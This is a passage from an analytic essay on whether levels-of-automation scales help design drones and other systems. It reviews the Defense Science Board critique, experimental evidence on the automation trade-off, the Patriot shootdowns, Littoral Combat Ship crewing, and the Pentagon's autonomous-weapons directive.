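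According to a 2013 report for the Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines began with policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. They concluded from experience that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer independently. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. This is good support for the task force's conceptual claim, because the airlines had tried the alternative. It is weaker evidence against the defenders of levels, because they recommend describing automation function by function, as a pilot does when reporting "autopilot on, automatic throttle off".

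Levels have also been tried in oil drilling. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil-services company Schlumberger, told a workshop in 2014 that a technical group had gone over two well-known level scales during five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone at the workshop found levels useful, and nobody said yes. People stay silent at workshops for many reasons, so this proves little by itself. But the group had given levels a fair trial and found them too abstract for designing drilling automation, and the task force had the same complaint about using them for drones.

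Levels also don't address some design questions. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to consider whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member should communicate with the automation privately or in front of everyone. They found no guidance in the research on levels. A defender could reply that a scale for sharing one function was never meant to organise a crew. Jamieson and Skraaning only partly side with the critics at IHMC, however, and warn that a model built only on teamwork or trust would narrow a designer's choices as levels do.

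### The reply that names the board

Jamieson and Skraaning make their case without discussing the Defense Science Board. The reply that does name it is in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs that a committee wrote for the Air Force Research Laboratory. The committee groups the board's report with the 2013 myths article and a 2002 paper by Sidney Dekker and David Woods. These critics, it says, call levels unscientific or useless, tied to a fixed division of work, and inclined to treat people and machines as substitutes. It then states that Kaber and Endsley refute the criticisms, for four reasons:

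1. Levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, because they show the ways people and machines can share control of a function.
2. Levels offer a systematic way to find out how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance.
3. Levels can change during use.
4. Levels describe decisions that designers have to make in any case.

The third reason refutes the claim that levels are necessarily fixed. The first is also persuasive, since the task force's own framework lacks such a vocabulary. The second depends on experiments. In their covering letter to the Defense Science Board report, the co-chairs complained that the studies of levels grouped functions for "generalized scenarios", whereas the National Academies committee thinks that general findings about levels can help with particular designs.

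The fourth reason is the hardest to answer. The drone's designer must decide whether the computer needs the operator's approval to change route or changes it unless the operator objects, whether or not these options are called levels 5 and 6. But this is a better reason to name the arrangements than to rank them, and "acts with approval" and "acts unless stopped" would work as well as 5 and 6. Ranking becomes useful when someone wants to claim, for example, that operators notice less as the level rises, or to set a limit, such as that target selection may not be automated above level 5.

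These four reasons do not amount to a refutation, because none of them addresses the charge that programmes treated levels as milestones and neglected the operators as a result. The verdict is also not independent, since Endsley chaired the committee and the chapter's main diagram and table of findings are reprinted from her work. The other side has the same weakness, because Woods contributed to all three of the critical works that the committee lists. Much of this dispute is between two small groups of researchers who have disagreed for decades.

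The rest of the chapter is less partisan and covers other choices besides level, including who changes the level during use. Operators can prepare for changes they make themselves but may be too busy to make them, and changes made by the machine can surprise them. The committee also considers how detailed the operator's instructions must be. Two drones that fly themselves might be at the same level even though one needs 40 waypoints and the other needs a single order. With a "Playbook", the operator calls up a preset behaviour, such as searching a stretch of road, and adjusts it.

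The committee also wants research on how people can manage several systems at different levels. It keeps levels but finds too few methods for analysing in detail how people and machines interact, and it counts work by Johnson and Bradshaw, who are critics of levels, among the promising efforts to develop such methods. The US Air Force similarly planned for many functions at "varying levels of autonomy".

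### Scharre's three dimensions

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, looked for a middle way while the board's report was still recent. In War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, he explains the board's rejection of levels by the fact that different writers' levels rarely agree. He declines to add another chart of levels. Instead he separates three things that people mean by "autonomy":

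| Dimension | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human-machine relationship | Whether the machine waits for a person, runs while a person can step in, or runs when nobody can | Semi-autonomous, human-supervised, fully autonomous |
| Complexity of the machine | How simple its responses are | A trip wire, a programmable thermostat, a robot that taught itself to walk |
| Task | What the machine decides, and how much is at risk | Making toast, setting off a mine |

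He wants the third dimension because the first two don't distinguish a toaster from a mine. Both use simple switches and run without human control once someone has set them, but the consequences of a mistake are very different.

Scharre's first dimension is itself a level scale, with three ordered steps from a machine that stops for human input to one that nobody can interrupt. The first two steps correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's list. His terms are also open to his own complaint about levels. The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap also called its top level "fully autonomous", but it allowed a person to step in, perhaps after a long delay, which Scharre's definition rules out. A commander who knew only the roadmap's meaning might send out an aircraft that was "fully autonomous" in Scharre's sense, believing that someone could recall it.

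Scharre changes what the scale measures, saying that a machine is semi-autonomous or autonomous only with respect to a task. A self-driving car does the driving, but a person still chooses the destination. He can therefore call "full autonomy" meaningless and still define "fully autonomous", because the first phrase describes a whole machine and the second describes how it does one task. He mentions that guidance from several NATO countries had also recommended speaking of autonomous functions instead of autonomous vehicles. His position on this point is very close to Endsley's, although he presents it as an alternative to levels.

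The second dimension, complexity, also has an order, though Scharre admits that its boundaries are unclear. It is less useful to a designer than the first because complexity is not the same as ability. The steam engine's governor was very simple but ran by itself, while a sophisticated planning program may need constant help. Self-sufficiency, in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense, would be more useful to the designer. The tasks in the third dimension differ in kind, so they don't form a scale.

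Scharre calls the three dimensions independent, and logically they are, because any one can change while the others stay the same. But they are connected in design, because how closely a person should supervise a machine depends on the task and on how well the machine does it.

His most useful suggestion for planners is to aim for "operationally-relevant autonomy", meaning enough to do the job. He thought an aircraft that takes off, lands and flies between points under human supervision already had enough for many missions, as did a ground vehicle following a leader in a convoy. A ground vehicle crossing cluttered terrain without a radio link did not have enough yet. Each target depends on the mission rather than simply being the next step up a scale. This answers the task force's complaint about roadmaps more directly than Kaber's finer levels do, and planners can still assign a level to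 each task.

### Where the sides part

Little dispute remains about grading whole vehicles, since the task force rejected it and Parasuraman and colleagues, Endsley and Scharre all grade something smaller. They still disagree with the critics about how much the smaller grades capture. Even a correct level for every function on the drone leaves out the team leader who has to replace it when it heads home.

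Defenders of levels offer even less resistance to the complaint about roadmaps. Kaber wants to use levels to sketch and compare designs, and Wickens wants to use them to predict how people will perform, but neither use requires each new drone to be at a higher level than the last.

Using levels as public labels raises a separate problem, because a label short enough for car buyers has to leave things out. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the SAE scale excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, so two cars with the same level may differ in whether they brake for a pedestrian. Buyers can accept this if they know what the label omits. But a scale that works as a label is not necessarily a good design tool, because designers may need far more detail than a label can hold.

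The deepest disagreement is about design. The task force, Cummings, and Jamieson and Skraaning think levels give designers little or no help. Kaber, Endsley and Wickens think that moving a function up or down a level affects people consistently enough for designers to plan around it. If they are right, levels do more than name a designer's options. Someone choosing between level 5, where the drone asks before it changes route, and level 6, where it changes route unless the operator objects, could estimate how many more bad routes the operator would miss at level 6.

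## Whether levels predict how people perform

Autonomy levels are useful to designers if knowing a function's level lets them predict how well its operator will perform. Researchers usually test this by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation and then making something go wrong. The 2012 task force drew on some of this research, although it advised the Pentagon to stop using levels. Its bibliography lists a 1997 paper by Kaber and Endsley on intermediate levels of automation.

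Wickens defends the disputed prediction that more automation helps while the machine works but does more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. The harm is supposed to come from a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. For example, a drone operator who has approved good routes for a month may stop checking the weather.

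### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main evidence for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. It covers 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, starting with manual work at rank 0.

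The degree of automation combines stage and level, so it cannot rank a pair such as the earlier planners X and Y, where one machine flies and the other chooses. The researchers accepted this limit. None of the 18 experiments contained such a pair, so the limit did not distort their results, but those results would not help a designer choose between X and Y.

They also ranked the outcomes, giving two conditions different ranks if the difference between them was statistically significant in the original experiment and tied ranks if it was not. For each experiment, they then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order), and they averaged the results. In the table below, *p* is the probability of an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation made no difference.

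| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Printed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Operators' own ratings of workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, since 12 of the 16 experiments scored above zero and only one scored below. Worse performance after a breakdown is less certain, although five of the nine experiments showed it. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

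The workload result is weaker than its printed *p* makes it look. The test statistic beside it is −1.28, which gives a *p* of about 0.11 for 12 experiments. More automation lowered workload in six of the experiments but raised it considerably in two.

The averages also don't measure effect sizes. In an experiment with two conditions, a significant difference scores +1 or −1 whether it is one second or one minute. An experiment too small to detect anything scores 0, as does a large one that shows the effect is close to zero. The researchers chose this method because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

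A designer deciding whether a drone should ask before it changes route (level 5) or change route unless the operator objects (level 6) needs to know how large the effects are. Suppose that, compared with level 5, level 6 does *b* more good each time the planner is right and *c* more harm each time it is wrong, and that the planner is wrong in a share *q* of cases. Level 6 is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*b* > *qc*. With one error in 1,000, *c* must be less than 999 times *b*. The meta-analysis gives reason to think that *b* and *c* are both positive, but it doesn't estimate either, so the designer still can't decide.

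### The boundary at choosing an action

The four researchers thought the step from analysing information to recommending or choosing actions mattered most. In the six experiments where the added automation took that step, the trade-off was much sharper, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

The researchers' explanation is that choosing an action makes a person work through the situation. People also tend to remember what they produce themselves better than what they are shown. If software only predicts where a storm will be, a drone operator still has to think of a way around it, but not if the software proposes a route. The researchers therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure is a serious concern. This is more specific than the older advice to prefer medium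 levels. Their results did not support that advice, because they found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with scores of −0.82 and −1. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran both, and two of those three also wrote the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is much weaker evidence because it averages two related experiments rather than six. The boundary also would not help anyone choose between levels 5 and 6, since the computer selects the action at both.

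An experiment on simulated combat flying gives the idea some further support. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compares manual, partly automated and fully automated targeting. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots tracked worst when targeting was manual, and they responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. Making the final decision seems to have kept them more alert. However, responding more slowly on a monitoring task is not the same as failing to recover after the targeting system makes a mistake.

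Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, place the danger earlier, at the analysis stage. They argue that when artificial intelligence replaces a person's analysis instead of supporting it, the person may become a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. If so, the storm prediction could cause some of this harm before the software proposes any route. They argue this rather than measure it, but it is a reason to test the analysis stage separately before treating it as safe to automate.

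### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Most of the 18 experiments used students, who may behave differently from people who have run a plant for years. Jamieson and Skraaning, who want to discard levels, went back to data from the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes two experiments from 2002 that used simulators of a whole plant and varied how much of an operating procedure a computer carried out.

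In the first experiment, at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient. The amount of automation had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. The published statistics are consistent with six participants, each working under three conditions. Most were engineers, not licensed operators, although a later table in the same slides says they were licensed. They worked alone and were free to ignore the procedure system. Given these limitations, the lack of a detectable effect is weak evidence that there was none.

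The second experiment is the more important one. Jamieson and Skraaning later published it as a test of the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of three licensed operators each worked with four degrees of automation, starting with a manual condition. They first spent 30 minutes checking the plant's pressure relief system, in which 16 small pilot valves had to open and close. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to stop the flow by closing a second valve, called a block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak, followed, and then an automatic reactor shutdown. Each involved the faulty valve again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. The scenario had four versions, with different valves and disturbances, so each crew faced a new one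 under each degree of automation.

The degree of automation had no detectable effect on response time, task performance or workload. Operators' awareness rose as the computer did more, contrary to the prediction. After each scenario, researchers asked operators how important eight readings, such as pressures and temperatures, had been. They measured awareness by comparing these answers with those of plant experts. The upward trend accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores.

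By contrast, the operators themselves reported poorer cooperation with the computer and more difficulty following the procedure as automation increased. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning mark the increased difficulty with the procedure as support for the lumberjack effect.

### The dispute over a proper test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections. The most basic is that the study tested the wrong kind of failure, because the valve stuck while the computer guiding the crew through the procedure kept working as designed. A computer that helps people manage faults might well help them more when it does more. The equivalent for the drone would be testing whether operators rely too much on the route planner by giving them a camera fault.

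Jamieson and Skraaning think this notion of failure is too narrow. The stuck valve stopped the computer from proceeding to its next step, and real automation often goes wrong because a valve or sensor it depends on is faulty. They develop the point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation safety events that a narrow definition fits poorly. Wickens himself takes a broader view in a set of slides, *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence*, where he lists a stuck hydraulic valve as an example of an automation failure. That example makes it hard to rule out the Halden experiment merely because the fault was in a valve, though it does not settle the matter, since a valve inside an automatic system differs from one that the system is only checking.

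Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, although the theory contrasts routine work with failure. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the performance result under routine work in a table in their 2018 reply to Kaber, but treated it as performance after a failure in their 2020 article. Either way, the experiment tested only half of the trade-off.

The finding on awareness is also open to doubt. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The timing of the questions is another problem, because a crew that was confused for 20 minutes could still have understood the fault by the end. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure, saying that it responded to changes of scenario and worked well in another Halden experiment. They also complain of a double standard, because the 2014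 meta-analysis counted some operator errors as signs of lost awareness. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the Halden measure a better test of what the crews knew when the valve stuck.

Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed the operators' opinions too readily. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the operators may have been unused to the new system. Either explanation fits the ratings. Experienced operators may notice that they are losing track of a process before their performance suffers, so the ratings are a reason to try a harder scenario, but they do not show that anyone performed worse.

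The last objection is that eight crews provide only eight measurements of crew performance for each degree of automation, so a real effect could easily escape notice. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). They put the power of this larger analysis at 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This makes a large effect on these tasks unlikely, but smaller effects could have gone undetected, and in a nuclear plant even a small one might matter.

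After the first scenario, the crews may also have expected a stuck valve, which would have made later failures easier to handle at every degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the solution never became routine and that crews still differed in whether and when they closed the block valve. Even so, repeating a fault all day is a poor way to test how operators would handle one they see once in a career.

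Wickens and colleagues conclude only that the effect's application to complex work "remains an open issue". This is a considerable concession, because the prediction matters more to designers of systems such as drones and power plants than to experimenters. Wickens and colleagues add that reports on aviation accidents often list loss of awareness as a possible cause. Such reports show that experienced crews can lose track of an automated aircraft, but not that this happens more often at higher levels of automation, because accident investigators don't count the flights on which highly automated aircraft had no problems.

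### Drones and cars

Jamieson and Skraaning also draw on evidence from outside Halden. The table in their 2018 reply identifies the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students. One, with airline pilots, found that routine performance improved with more automation. Another, with air traffic controllers, has a zero for all six measures in the table. The meta-analysis coded it that way, but Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), who ran the experiment, found that controllers performed better with the automated aid in normal conditions (*p* = 0.01). The remaining two concerned drones, so they are the most relevant to the task force's advice.

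Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) had military personnel reroute drones in a simulator. Theirs was the only one of the 16 experiments in which more automation went with worse routine performance, and they found no effect on awareness. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) had military personnel supervise several drones at once in a futuristic scenario and found no significant effect on performance or awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the predictions in complex work.

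But the zeros for the drone experiments mean only that the researchers detected no significant difference. Calhoun's team had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three at each level. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, performance tended to be worse under "management by exception", in which the computer acts unless the operator objects (*p* = 0.07), especially when the drones needed a lot of replanning. The experiment compared almost exactly the drone designer's two options, levels 5 and 6, and the difference was in the direction that defenders of levels would expect. With three people per level, the experiment is too small to justify choosing a design or to show that the level makes no difference.

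Research on cars has many more participants to draw on, but it has not produced a consistent answer either. In a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Differences between cars, roads and drivers could explain some of the disagreement. If so, a designer would need to know about those as well as the level to predict performance.

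### What the experiments can support

Laboratory and simulator studies have nearly opposite weaknesses. In a laboratory, researchers can change one function, keep everything else the same and recruit enough people to detect a modest effect. But the tasks are usually simple, and the automation often fails several times a session with no cause that participants could learn to recognise. Experienced operators often know when their equipment is unreliable and watch it more closely under those conditions. A simulator lets them use that knowledge, but licensed crews are scarce, so large samples are hard to recruit.

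Researchers can surprise a crew with its first failure only once, which makes the shortage worse. Comparing four degrees of automation with 20 crews at each would take 80 crews, or 240 operators in crews of three. If each crew worked under all four degrees instead, 20 crews would be enough, but three of every four failures would come after a crew's first. Neither side has run the 80-crew experiment, so they disagree partly about whether to trust results from many students or a few professionals in the meantime.

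The evidence supports a cautious designer in using the trade-off as a warning. If software begins to choose routes as well as predict the weather, the designer has reason to check whether operators can still find a route when the software is wrong. That check would need the actual display and crew. Levels would then help the designer decide what to test, rather than predict the result.

Even if the trade-off were well established, it would support using levels only for single functions, because the controlled experiments varied the automation of one particular task, such as carrying out a procedure or rerouting a drone. They are not evidence that a label for a whole drone, which the task force rejected, would predict anything about its crew's performance.

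Two more Halden studies in Jamieson and Skraaning's slides come closer to testing automation at that scale. In one, run in 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. A search of the data flagged 17 probable cases in which a crew had lost touch with the process, against 127 in which it had not. After experts reviewed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study concentrated on high automation, so it can't show whether crews would have done better with less automation.

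The other study, from 1998, shows how hard it is to assign a level of automation to a whole plant. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had developed six realistic scenarios and classified each as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications by counting the automatic devices active in each scenario, how long they ran and how often operators had to take over from them manually. None of their formulas reproduced the experts' judgments, and by changing the formula they could justify almost any classification. A researcher who wanted to show that crews perform worse at higher levels could have chosen a formula that gave the highest levels to the scenarios where crews performed worst.

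## Whether level scales caused brittle, heavily staffed systems

The task force claimed that programmes had used level scales as roadmaps, and that this had led to brittle machines and extra staff. This is a claim about history, so laboratory experiments can't settle it. An experiment can show that operators lose track of a highly automated machine, but not why a programme office ordered it.

Proving that level scales caused brittle, heavily staffed systems would require evidence from a programme whose requirements set a level, such as "level 3 by 2010". The programme's records would have to show that developers built computer functions to reach that level while neglecting the operators' displays, tools or training. That neglect would also have to be the cause of the programme's failures or extra staff. Developers can neglect operators for many reasons, so the case would be much stronger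 if a similar programme had set no level and avoided these problems.

### The missing programme

The Defense Science Board names no programme in which level scales caused brittle or heavily staffed systems. It gives friendly-fire deaths and unsustainable staffing costs as two examples of what brittle autonomy leads to, but it does not connect either with a level. It blames them on designers who added autonomy without considering the effects on the whole system. In their slides, Murphy and Shields warn that coordinating people and machines "may require more people or investment", but they do not attribute this to levels either.

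Some of the task force's own findings count against the claim. In its appendix on maritime systems, it reports that acquisition programmes "do not have distinct autonomy requirements". A programme without such requirements can't have required a particular level of autonomy. According to the acquisition chapter, designers of early drones worked mainly on the aircraft and secondarily on the operator's control station, and paid little attention to autonomy. If levels had drawn attention to the computer at the operator's expense, one would expect autonomy to have received more attention than the control station.

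The task force also criticised an all-or-nothing view of autonomy. Sheridan and Verplank's list has eight steps between its two extremes, so anyone who took it seriously would have been less likely to hold that view.

Levels could have done harm before anyone wrote a requirement, because a roadmap can influence research funding years earlier. That might explain why research concentrated on navigation, although neither the 1978 list nor the Pentagon's four-level table ranks navigation above other functions.

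### Prototypes rushed to war

The acquisition chapter contains a rival explanation. Most early programmes aimed to show that a remotely operated aircraft could watch an area for longer than a crewed one, and their designers gave little thought to which functions a computer could take over. When the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created urgent demand, the services sent the prototypes to the front. None of the uncrewed systems had formally completed operational testing before release. Spare parts were often unavailable, and troops often learned to use the equipment in combat.

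Troops also found new uses for drones. They used armed surveillance drones to both find and attack targets, and soldiers on the ground received video directly from drones overhead. The number of deployed uncrewed aircraft grew from 54 in 2001 to nearly 8,000 in 2011. When a system reached its limits in a new job, the usual response was to add people.

The timing supports this explanation. The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap appeared after engineers had designed the drones already at war, so it could not have influenced them. Earlier roadmaps could have had some influence, but the task force does not trace any fielded design to one.

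The staffing figures also fit the rival explanation better. According to the task force, one drone patrol needed 19 analysts, but new wide-area cameras could raise that number to 2,000. The cameras would cause this increase even if the aircraft's autonomy stayed the same. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member, while the Army took three months to train one for the same position. Both services worked under the same Pentagon roadmaps, so the roadmaps alone can't explain the difference.

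These are the task force's own figures, and the 2,000 analysts are a projection by a panel that wanted more automated analysis. An audit would be a better test if it sorted the posts by cause, separating people who keep a patrol running around the clock from people who handle a new sensor or make up for a missing computer function. The rival explanation also lacks a comparison, since no system had gone through full testing before release. But the task force observes that other advanced equipment rushed into combat had similar problems, which suggests that haste can cause them without an autonomy scale.

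Ground robots provide a more concrete example of brittleness. A task force member who served in Afghanistan in 2009 interviewed soldiers who cleared roads of bombs. The enemy hid bombs in culverts under the road and sometimes placed a cement block in front, which could keep the robot out. Soldiers wanted to adapt their robots in the field, but under a rule about property they had no authority to do so and could have had to pay for any damage. These robots were remote-controlled, which put them near the bottom of any level scale.

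### The Patriot shootdowns

The task force supports its remark about friendly-fire deaths partly with a 2012 book chapter by John Hawley and Anna Mares on Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars*, a later account of what went wrong, Hawley (2017) counts these as two of only 11 engagements.

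Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list.

Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was too brittle to use against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

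Crews used the automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to control each step. After the war, the Army had great confidence in the automatic mode, and it then reduced both the training and the experience level of its crews.

In the first shootdown of 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterward, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before Patriot fired. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready.

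This precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, its seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F-18.

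The director could not tell from the mode's name alone whether Patriot could fire without further human action. When the launchers were on standby, someone had to act first, which resembled level 5, and when they were ready, the system was at level 6. A single order could make that change, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The task force's echelon view suits this accident well because it focuses designers on the coordination between a battalion and its batteries. But a designer who had assigned the firing function a level for each launcher setting would have found the same danger.

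Hawley's main criticism is that the Army trusted the system naively. Training was short and relied on rote drills, and operators moved to other jobs before they became experts. The automatic mode also gave them few chances to influence a decision. Supervision was difficult in any case, because nothing happened for long periods. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

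No level scale appears among these causes, although Hawley uses "automation level" as an ordinary description. He would probably have mentioned a scale if one had been involved, because he had worked with Hoffman and Bradshaw and cites their 2013 critique of levels. A scale is also an unlikely source of the automatic mode because the Army deployed Safeguard in the early 1970s, before Sheridan and Verplank published their list in 1978.

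Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns proved him right. But the Army's board of inquiry also criticised the rote drills. The board blamed an individual more than Hawley does, recommending a reprimand for the tactical director because he did not stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

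Before 1984, some people in the Army already wanted automatic to be Patriot's preferred mode. The task force attributes this attitude to level scales, but here it seems to have developed without one. According to Hawley, Patriot had an automatic mode because the logic was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War situations.

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. The Army later improved oversight and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

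He thought the Defense Science Board's 2012 report was generally very well done, but that it and similar publications tended to understate how hard it is for people to supervise such systems. He doubts that even a well-trained person can reliably supervise a complex machine that seldom needs help. If he is right, designing people's roles and the machine together would reduce the danger but not remove it, whether or not the designers used levels.

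### A warship with 40 sailors

The Navy originally planned a crew of only 40 for the Littoral Combat Ship, a small and highly automated warship. *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, says the minimal crew was supposed to lower operating and support costs. Contractors were to do much of the maintenance.

In 2013 the Navy sent the first ship, USS Freedom, to Singapore to try out the idea. Breaking Defense obtained the auditors' study before publication, and The Dragon's Tales (2014) excerpts two of the main figures from the resulting Breaking Defense article. The Navy had raised the core crew from 40 to 50, the most the ship could accommodate. Sailors still averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and engineers slept less.

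If the 50 crew members each spent all of those two missing hours of sleep working, they did 100 extra hours of work a day, as much as about eight more people working 12-hour days. On this rough estimate, the ship needed 58 people, 45% more than the original plan. The estimate leaves out the contractors, whose rigid schedule brought the ship back to Singapore every month and limited how far it could sail.

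The expected savings did not appear. A later GAO report, using data from February 2020, puts the planned cost of operating and maintaining 35 ships at about $61 billion, or $1.7 billion each. Defense News' *High operating costs cloud the future of littoral combat ships* (2021) reports that the Navy's top officer blamed the minimal-crew model for driving up costs. *Overhaul of Littoral Combat Ship Program Likely to Increase Risks and Costs*, by the watchdog group POGO, also blames the ship's unreliability. By then the Navy had decided to replace the original crewing plan with significantly larger crews.

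The audits and press accounts describe a target for the number of sailors, not for a level of autonomy. Yet that target did the kind of harm the task force expected from levels. It was easy to state and check, but it did not show how much work would remain for people or who would do it. A planner could have used the task force's echelon view to find the missing maintenance work if maintenance crews were listed as users.

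The task force warned against treating machines as simple substitutes for people, but it also used the Littoral Combat Ship as an example of how to reduce staffing, because the Navy was combining the ship's drone and helicopter crews. People in the Navy already knew about problems with the ship's crewing. A U.S. House hearing record describes an internal review from early 2012, months before the task force reported, that criticised the crewing and the plan for using the ship.

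### Scales as one possible cause

Patriot and the Littoral Combat Ship support the more general part of the task force's argument. The Army relied on automation without preparing the people who supervised it, the Navy cut a crew without allowing for the work that remained, and both had serious trouble as a result. But there is no sign that either service followed a level scale, so giving up levels would probably not have prevented these problems.

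A level scale could still have made matters worse in other programmes. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers neglect operators in 70% of programmes without a scale and 80% of programmes with one. The harm from the scale would be hard to see, because of every eight programmes that used a scale and neglected their operators, seven would probably have neglected them anyway.

A difference that small would also be hard to detect by counting. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher would need good records from nearly 300 programmes of each kind, far more than anyone is likely to find. Detailed documents from a few programmes would be more useful. The task force's claim would be much stronger if, for example, a contract required level 4 and the minutes of a design meeting showed engineers dropping an operator's display to meet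 that requirement.

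## What Pentagon policy and planning documents did with the advice

A Pentagon document could show the task force's influence by citing the 2012 report, using distinctive terms such as "cognitive echelon" and "trade space", or removing a level scale that an earlier edition had printed. Similar ideas alone are weaker evidence, because many of the task force's ideas were already in circulation. For example, the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap, published eight months before the task force delivered its report, called for autonomy that would change with the operator's workload.

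### A weapons policy built on one function

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is dated 21 November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board forwarded the task force's report. As the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after a person has switched it on.

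The label depends only on that function. A missile-carrying version of the drone watching the road would be "semi-autonomous" if a person chose every target, even if it could steady itself, fly around storms and return home alone. A gun bolted to a ship's deck would be "autonomous" if it picked out incoming missiles and fired at them by itself.

The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has three main categories. They correspond roughly to steps on Sheridan and Verplank's list:

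| Category | Who selects the target | What people can do afterwards | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Sometimes nothing, as with a homing missile in flight | 5 or below |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop the engagement | 6 |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing | 7 or above |

The directive gives priority to the choice of target, so its categories do not rank weapons by how much control people have. The ship's gun is in a more autonomous category than the homing missile, even though the crew can stop the gun at any time and the missile may be impossible to recall. Someone who cared most about stopping a mistake would rank the two weapons the other way round. Ranking Planners X and Y raises the same problem, because one chose the route and the other flew it.

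The directive's categories mainly determine which weapons need extra scrutiny. The Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack.

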